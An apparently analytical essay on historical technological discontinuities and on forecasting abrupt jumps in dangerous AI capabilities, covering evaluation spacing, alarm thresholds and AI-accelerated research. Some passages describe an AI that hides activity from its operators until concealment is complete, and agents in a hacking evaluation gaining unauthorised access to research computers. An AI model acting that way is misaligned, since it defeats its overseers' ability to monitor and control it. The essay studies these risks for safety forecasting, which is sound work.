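The number of jumps also varied with the type of measure. Sixteen trends measured a feature that was not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these produced 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and these produced two jumps, neither of more than a century of progress. AI benchmarks are more like these six, because developers work hard to raise the scores. Six trends are a small sample, but they suggest that 32% is too high for benchmarks.

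### Sempere's collection and the 5% figure

To try to avoid a bias towards dramatic cases, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took the 50 technologies in *A prior for technological discontinuities* from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called the jump "big" in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%).

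Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, so his big jumps are not equivalent to AI Impacts' robust ones. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass the stricter test, or 8% of the technologies. A reply from AI Impacts gives his guess some support. The group had already studied eight of the technologies on his list, seven of which he considered plausible big jumps, and had found large, robust jumps in three.

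Some of his cases also mix better performance with wider use. For example, he counts petroleum, an industry that took off around 1850, but people can switch to a new fuel very quickly even if it is only somewhat better than the old one.

The lower figure of 5% comes from an online debate among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. To illustrate an argument, the AI researcher Rohin Shah assumed that 1 technology in 20 had made a sudden leap in something people cared about, and he used that rate as his starting estimate for AI. Sempere objected that his own count gave a much higher rate.

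The two figures conflict less than they seem to. Sempere's 24% is the chance of a big jump at any time in a technology's history, while the debate was about a jump at the stage when AI reaches roughly human ability. Among technologies that had a big jump, Sempere estimated the chance at about 1% a year. His 8% for large, robust jumps is also close to Shah's 5%. The evidence favours Sempere's claim that big jumps are fairly common over the life of a technology, but it does not show that one is likely at any given moment.

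Others in the debate doubted that such rates were useful. Rob Bensinger argued that in 1800, nobody could have used the history of boats and buildings to predict how powerful a bomb based on new physics would be. Shah accepted that new physics would be a reason to move away from 5%, but saw nothing comparable in AI. Richard Ngo thought past cases could still show how rare great leaps of insight are.

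Sempere's earlier study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, shows how much the size of a jump depends on how it is defined. It puts the *Great Eastern* about 40 years ahead, compared with AI Impacts' 400. Sempere counted the years until someone built a longer ship, in 1899, whereas AI Impacts estimated how long ships would have taken to reach that size at the old rate of growth. In the same study, Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit came one year early on a straight-line trend in the time needed to circle the Earth, but 27.5 years early on a logarithmic trend.

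### The AI records compared

The next table applies the years-of-progress measure to the AI records. A cell is empty if the value cannot be calculated from the data or the cause is unclear.

| Record | Years covered | Longest test gap | Largest step, years early | Baseline | Main cause | Years early on another scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face verification | 1993–2010 | 5 years | 9.4 (2006) | average since 1993, log error | better algorithms | 3.4, log odds |
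| Police face search | 2010–2018 | almost 5 years | 23 (2018) | NEC, 2010–2013, log error | neural networks, larger training sets | 2.8, raw error |
| Face search among 12 million | 2018–2026 | | 1.7 (2018) | 2013–2018, log error | | 3.5, raw error |
| Telephone speech | 1995–2022 | almost 7 years | 5 (2015) | average since 2000, log error | neural networks, more training speech | 3, raw error |
| ImageNet | 2010–2017 | 1 year | 4.1 (2012) | 2010–2011, log error | neural network, graphics processors, large dataset | 3, raw error |
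| Chess | 1984–2023 | 1 year | 4 (2008) | straight line in ratings | partly faster test computers | |
| Go | 1997–2017 | | 4 to 8 (2015), or 5 to 10.5 on full hardware | one or half a stone a year | neural networks, company team, hardware | |
| Protein structure, hardest targets | 2002–2020 | 2 years | 7.3 (2020) | 2012–2018, log error | company team, new design | 2.2, points |
| Language models, combined scale | 2023–2025 | | 0.75 (2024) | trend before April 2024 | training in reasoning | |
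| Language models, no written reasoning | 2019–2026 | | 2 to 3 (2026) | one doubling a year | | |
| Hacking tests | 2023–2026 | | 0.6 (2026) | trend since early 2025 | | |
| Virology questions | 2026 | 2 months | | | | |

Only the police face searches clearly pass the ten-year cut-off, and that result spans a gap of almost five years. It also falls short of the cut-off when measured by raw error. NEC's miss rate had been falling by about half a percentage point a year and had only 4.1 points left to fall, so even a perfect program in 2018 would have been only about three years ahead of that trend.

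The other results stay below ten years, although AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 can exceed that threshold under certain assumptions about hardware, the baseline rate or the best possible score. The 2022 gain on protein complexes may also have been a jump, but there is no comparable series of earlier scores to measure it against.

The absence of a clear jump in the AI records is only weak evidence about how often jumps occur. Together, the records cover about 150 years. AI Impacts' trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, and at that rate the chance of at least one in 150 years is about 14%. At Sempere's rate of 1% a year, the chance is 78%. The absence of a jump is therefore some evidence against the higher rate but almost no evidence about the lower one. Sempere's standard for a big jump is also looser, and he might well have counted AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2.

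### Causes and who could see them coming

A new method usually takes years to spread, because each group has to adopt it and gather data for it. Deep networks matched the best older speech recognizers in 2011, won ImageNet in 2012 and began breaking face recognition records on news photographs in 2014. By 2018 they had transformed the results of NIST's police search tests. A researcher who followed all these fields had years of notice, but a police force that relied on those tests saw modest progress up to 2013 and then no new results until 2018.

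This difference matters when judging whether progress was gradual. One critic replied to Sempere that it helps little if a few specialists watched a number rise smoothly without knowing its importance. The critic asked whether progress in large ships had looked continuous from Tokugawa Japan. For warning purposes, it matters more whether the people who had to respond could see the change in time.

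A sudden increase in spending can also put a result ahead of its trend, but how far ahead depends on how fast spending was already growing. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one participant estimated that a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion. That was about 10,000 times the cost of the largest AI projects at the time. But computing for the largest training runs was growing so quickly that the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. In a field whose budgets double every five years, the same increase would equal 66 years of growth.

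AlphaGo benefited from such an increase, although hardware explains only part of its lead. In a discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano argued that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump. On more modest hardware, AlphaGo's lead was four to eight years, which gives Christiano's argument some support.

AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 also came from well-funded company teams in fields where most rivals were small. In such a field, one determined person or group can have a large effect. Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a transatlantic telegraph cable and put in much of his own money. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, but the trade he built it for never had enough passengers, and the ship ran at a loss for years. As his example shows, a huge jump on one measure may be of little practical use.

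Christiano expects machine learning to become less jumpy as it grows. He argues that valuable gains attract many researchers, who use up the easy ones. Yudkowsky replied that core research teams often work poorly beyond about fifty people, and that a breakthrough does not always have weaker predecessors. The table supports Christiano only weakly. The steps in Go and protein structure were larger than those in language models, which fits his view, but language models were also improving much faster to begin with, so even a dramatic improvement equals only a few years of earlier progress.

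Image recognition had a threshold roughly like the one that delayed transatlantic flight. Convolutional networks could not compete on ordinary photographs until large datasets and fast processors arrived, but their progress was visible on smaller tasks, much as the speed of aircraft was visible before any could cross the ocean. Hacking tests that require a complete attack also have a threshold, and evaluators can see a model approaching it only if they score the separate steps.

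### Progress just before and after

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) suggests that progress usually speeds up before a major advance. For example, the laser followed rapid improvements in other intense light sources. Protein structure prediction also fits this pattern, because contact prediction had improved sharply by 2016. But speech recognition had probably stalled before the first deep network, and Go programs had slowed down before AlphaGo. Korzekwa also considers whether a stall may itself push researchers to try something different. So neither faster progress nor a stall is a reliable warning sign by itself.

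He also finds that first versions are nearly always poor. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks. The first deep speech network only matched the best older system, and other groups overtook the first AlphaFold within two years. AlphaGo was a strong exception, since it beat a professional in its first public result. Nuclear weapons were another, because wartime secrecy and scarce materials led the Manhattan Project to solve many practical problems before its first test.

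Korzekwa says that experts often disagree about which method will work until someone makes it work. An observer may therefore know that several methods are competing without knowing which to watch. He estimates a 50% chance, roughly, that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong, so they are better used as prompts for further checking than as forecasting rules.

The survey shows a clearer pattern in what follows a jump. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of its 38 trends, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but says the observation needs checking. Part of the link is automatic, because the first result after a speed-up is likely to be ahead of the old trend. Still, several more large improvements followed both AlexNet and AlphaGo. An unexpectedly good result is therefore a reason to test again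 soon, even if it is much less than ten years ahead of the old trend.

### Which benchmarks last

The long AI records are also a selected sample, and they probably contain fewer jumps than AI progress as a whole. Researchers keep using a benchmark as long as it separates good systems from bad ones, so the benchmarks that last are mostly those on which scores rise gradually. If a system goes from failure to near perfection in one step, the test soon stops being useful, and it may have too few earlier scores to calculate a baseline, as with the hacking range Zero Energy.

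Fame creates a bias in the opposite direction, because people remember AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold for seeming sudden and rarely propose an uneventful benchmark as an example. The two biases may not cancel out, and nobody has drawn a random sample of AI benchmarks to measure either.

Testers also aim new benchmarks just beyond what existing systems can do, which leaves room for improvement. Many records therefore begin near zero, and the first successes look like the sudden arrival of a skill. By then, the older, easier test on which that skill had been improving may no longer be in use.

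Fast progress also limits which benchmarks can show a jump. Models progressed through the hardest level of FrontierMath too quickly for any score on it to come ten years early. Face verification improved by about as much in log odds, but over 17 years, so a jump that large was possible.

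## Forecasting abrupt gains in dangerous capabilities

People who want early warning of a dangerous ability usually extend a trend and test new models against it. This works only if weaker versions of the ability come first and somebody recognises them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, both long-standing researchers on the risks of advanced AI, argued about this in September 2021, in a conversation that began with Yudkowsky's running comments on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

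### The dispute over smooth records

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already changes the world a great deal. He measures this by world economic output, which he expects to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

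Yudkowsky accepts that some part of any development is continuous but doubts that this gives useful warning. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it was critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. A historian can always find a precursor, but it may have come too late, or done too little, for anyone to act on it.

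Yudkowsky's best example is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and that features nobody is optimising often change fast. Developers do optimise AI for usefulness, so he expects its usefulness to grow more steadily. Yudkowsky answers that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain still produced a mind that could work out nuclear physics, so small changes with such large effects must exist. This shows that such a leap is possible, but not how likely current methods are to produce one.

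Christiano's reply works better for commercial skills than for dangerous ones. Companies compete to make models good at programming, and hacking skill improves largely as a side effect, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its gain in hacking after Moonshot removed the material on cyberattacks. By Christiano's reasoning, such side effects can change faster than the skills developers are targeting. AI Impacts' survey is consistent with this, since most of its jumps were in features other than the product's main purpose.

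The test records still support Christiano's view that skills grow gradually. Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of a simulated network attack, on average, before Mythos Preview completed a whole attack. But forecasting from gradual growth requires choosing the right measure in advance. Mohammed AlQuraishi came much closer to predicting AlphaFold 2's main score than its fine accuracy, which is what let biologists use predictions in place of some experiments.

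The economic half of the dispute is still open because ordinary growth today fits both views. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay ordinary until very advanced AI arrives, partly because regulation slows the use of weaker systems. Christiano expects growth to rise visibly before then, but only as AI becomes far more powerful.

Smooth progress can also be very fast. Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs and AI that could do all of them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

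### How steady gains change outcomes abruptly

A small gain in skill can have a large effect if it makes a new way of working possible. Suppose an AI agent has to make 100 decisions to complete an attack, and its mistakes are independent.

| Errors per decision | Mistakes per attack | Attacks completed with no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% |

At a 10% error rate, a person has to watch the agent and correct it about ten times per attack, so the number of attacks depends on how many skilled people are available. At 1%, the attacker can let the agent run unattended and abandon the attempts that fail. The number of attacks then depends on computing power, and an attacker with money can buy a lot of that quickly. This shift may occur even if the error rate falls steadily.

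Falling costs can also make a danger appear suddenly. GPT-6 Astra's median solution to the AISI's hardest hacking range cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra's cost $168. If a real network of similar difficulty were worth $300 to a criminal, attacking it would lose money with the first model and make money with the second. Networks vary in value, so attacks on them would become profitable at different times. If they were all worth the same, attacks could become profitable everywhere within one generation of models.

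Yudkowsky gives a third case, in which the AI has a reason to wait. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators would still get caught, so it does nothing suspicious, but it may act once it can hide everything. Its ability to hide could improve gradually while its observed behaviour changed all at once.

Some obstacles delay the consequences of a new capability. Yudkowsky notes that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. Criminals do not wait for approval, so hacking skill may cause harm faster than medical skill produces benefits. Biological weapons differ from hacking because they also require materials and laboratory skill.

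It is hard to say how large a gain in capability is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, where each degree means the same increase in heat. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much more it can do in the world. Testers therefore need to base their alarm levels on what a model could do at each score rather than on the shape of the trend.

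### Test spacing and safety margins

The time between tests determines how far below the danger level an alarm must be. If an ability doubles every d months and testers check it every m months, it grows between tests by a factor of:

growth = 2^(m/d)

METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, according to the news report that Faisal cites. At that rate they grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold under METR's original estimate. *METR Time Horizons* calculated the same tenfold rate from an earlier update.

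In the next table, a model counts as dangerous when it succeeds in half its attempts at some harmful task. Testers have to raise the alarm at a success rate low enough that a model just below it at one test will still be below 50% at the next. The last two columns add a single jump worth a year of progress, which multiplies the growth by another factor of ten.

| Time between tests | Growth, steady pace | Alarm level | Growth with the jump | Alarm level with the jump |
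|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 41% | 18-fold | 15% |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 33% | 32-fold | 11% |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 20% | 102-fold | 6% |

The alarm levels come from METR's formula for the chance of success, with its slope, b, set to 0.6, which roughly matches Opus 4.6's results. A steeper slope would require lower alarm levels.

Frequent testing works well when capability grows steadily. Someone who tests every three months instead of every year can set the alarm at a 41% success rate instead of 20%. Frequent testing helps much less with a jump, because most of the growth arrives in one model and no extra test can catch it halfway. In that case, the alarm has to be set at 15% even with a test every three months.

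A tenfold jump is large but plausible. GPT-6 Astra's horizon when working without written reasoning was probably 5 to 13 times that of GPT-5.5, released months earlier. A jump equal to ten years of progress at the present pace would be a ten-billion-fold increase, which no safety margin could cover. The jumps that matter for warning are therefore much smaller than the ten-year cut-off used for historical records.

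Testing against a low alarm level also takes more attempts. If a model's true success rate is 11%, there is a 31% chance that ten attempts will all fail. With thirty attempts, that chance falls to 3%.

The safety margin has to cover the time people need to respond as well as the time between tests. METR says a horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Each evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task, and people check the suspicious ones for cheating. If a test takes two weeks and a company then needs three months to put safeguards in place, a three-month testing schedule leaves 6.5 months between a missed alarm and effective protection. The required margin roughly doubles, from 1.8-fold to 3.5-fold.

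The 3.6-month doubling time may also be wrong for the ability being forecast. AISI's February estimate for hacking was 4.7 months, which implies 2.4-fold growth over six months instead of 3.2-fold. Naam found that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could handle in the company's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends implied. Fithian found some tenfold increases much easier than others, so a model may cross part of the scale faster than the average pace suggests. For biology, nobody has a long enough series to calculate a doubling time.

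### What developers do

AI companies schedule their tests mainly by model rather than by date. Their first safety policies scheduled tests by "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold safety margin, which was larger than the gap between tests. OpenAI's 2023 policy called for tests after every doubling. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training done after a model's main training run.

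These figures cannot be compared directly with the table, because nobody has a fixed rate for converting effective compute into time horizons, but the calendar limits can be. At the present pace, horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. In 2024 Anthropic revised its policy to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. When the companies wrote these rules, horizons were doubling every seven months, so they grew only 1.8-fold in six months. The same calendar limit now needs a much larger margin.

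Tests before release also miss the period when only the company's staff can use a model. Two months of staff use would add a factor of about 1.5 at the present pace. Some dangers can appear even earlier. On July 19, 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation gained unauthorised access to the company's research computers (dprkay links to the incident report).

Companies have begun to cover this period. In 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered the danger from automated research, but METR (2026) judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that the argument did not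 account for a large speed-up before full automation. METR also thought the staff survey behind the report was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

Outsiders have less data to forecast from. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and not for all of them. In May 2026, its list had no result for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

Abrupt gains are hardest to forecast in biology. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests for this threshold would reveal a step change in advance. His doubt seems justified, because setting a safety margin requires knowing how fast the ability grows and what score is dangerous. The biology record is too short to show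 the rate of growth. Laboratory trials would be the best evidence of what score is dangerous, but their results lag behind the newest models.

### How forecasters have done

A single model can arrive far ahead of the trend, so forecasters need wider safety margins to allow for that kind of surprise. The trend itself can also be steeper than expected, which calls for a better estimate of the pace.

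The best-known forecasting failure included both a sudden jump and faster progress than expected afterwards. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three years early. In log odds, the forecasters had expected a gain of 0.67 a year, but the actual gain was about 2.6 in roughly one year. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had reached about 95%, an average gain of 1.3 a year since Minerva, which was still above the forecast rate.

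In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025. A Google system had finished one point short of gold a year earlier, so the forecasters had mainly misjudged the pace of progress, and people who followed the contest had a year's notice.

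Others have taken seriously the possibility of jumps that did not happen. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) described reasonably compelling arguments that a huge increase in reasoning training might produce eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt found that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up without a very large jump. Six months after GPT-5, another model reached a horizon of about 12 hours.

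Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast erred in the other direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she recalled that when the longest horizon on record was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. That implied a doubling about every 5.8 months, or roughly fourfold growth in a year, whereas the latest measured pace is tenfold. An error of this size uses up as much of a safety margin as a sizeable jump, even though progress was not abrupt. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning training took up a large share of computing budgets, but the November figures show no slowdown yet.

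The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has been wrong in both directions within a year. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Kokotajlo moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change.

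Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029.

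Progress was faster than expected, but a year at 1.7 times the normal rate puts it only about eight months ahead, far short of a ten-year jump. The revision also shows how much one new piece of evidence can change a forecast. The group posted it quickly, acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors and called its explanation of what had gone wrong highly preliminary.

Most of these misses were errors about the pace of progress, and only Minerva looks much like a missed jump. This small sample of famous forecasts cannot give a reliable error rate, but it does suggest that a forecaster who worries only about jumps is neglecting the more common mistake of misjudging the pace.

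### AI that speeds up AI research

Every calculation of a safety margin assumes that the pace of progress will hold until the next test, but that pace will rise if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress into months.

Annual tests can't distinguish a doubling of the pace of progress from a jump worth a year of progress, because both produce two years' growth in one. With tests every three months, a doubled pace shows up as 3.2-fold growth at each test, while the jump shows up as 18-fold growth at a single test. If the pace has doubled, the tester can lower the alarm level after the first or second surprise. Frequent tests are therefore a better defence against faster research than against jumps, at least until research becomes so fast that a lot can change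 in three months.

The strongest evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR staff worked inside the company for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's index of general capability, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

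METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. Anthropic redacted evidence to avoid helping rival developers, so outsiders cannot check this properly. Even with full access, METR found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted evidence.

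Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In August it publicly described the gain from AI as large but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2x and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version.

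METR's public time horizons show a smaller change. Their doubling time fell from four months to 3.6, which makes growth about 11% faster. The newest horizons are too uncertain to rule out a larger change, and METR altered its tasks in between. Still, no one would have concluded from the public record alone that the earlier growth rate no longer held.

Faster progress can also have ordinary causes. On November 24, METR published an analysis of a sudden improvement in how well OpenAI's models predict text. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up the stage of training that teaches this skill for about two years, then applied the accumulated research all at once. Such a backlog produces a sudden jump and a short burst of growth, after which progress should slow again. If AI-driven research were the cause, progress would keep accelerating. A few more generations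 of models should help to distinguish these causes, but a safety team has to choose its safety margin before then.

Work that AI cannot yet speed up limits how far the acceleration can go. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that much faster coding may bring only modestly faster research, a personal view that some colleagues dispute. Suppose coding takes half of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 55% of its former time, a speed-up of 1.8, and even instant coding would at most double its speed. If AI can also choose and interpret experiments, that limit rises, and the next limit is the time needed to run the experiments on a finite supply of chips.

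The disagreement over these limits produces a range of dates. When Lifland and colleagues extend the recent pace with no further acceleration, they get a replacement for the best human researchers by the end of 2027. When they let automation feed back into progress and keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate, the median moves to February 2027. If the runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median is later than that.
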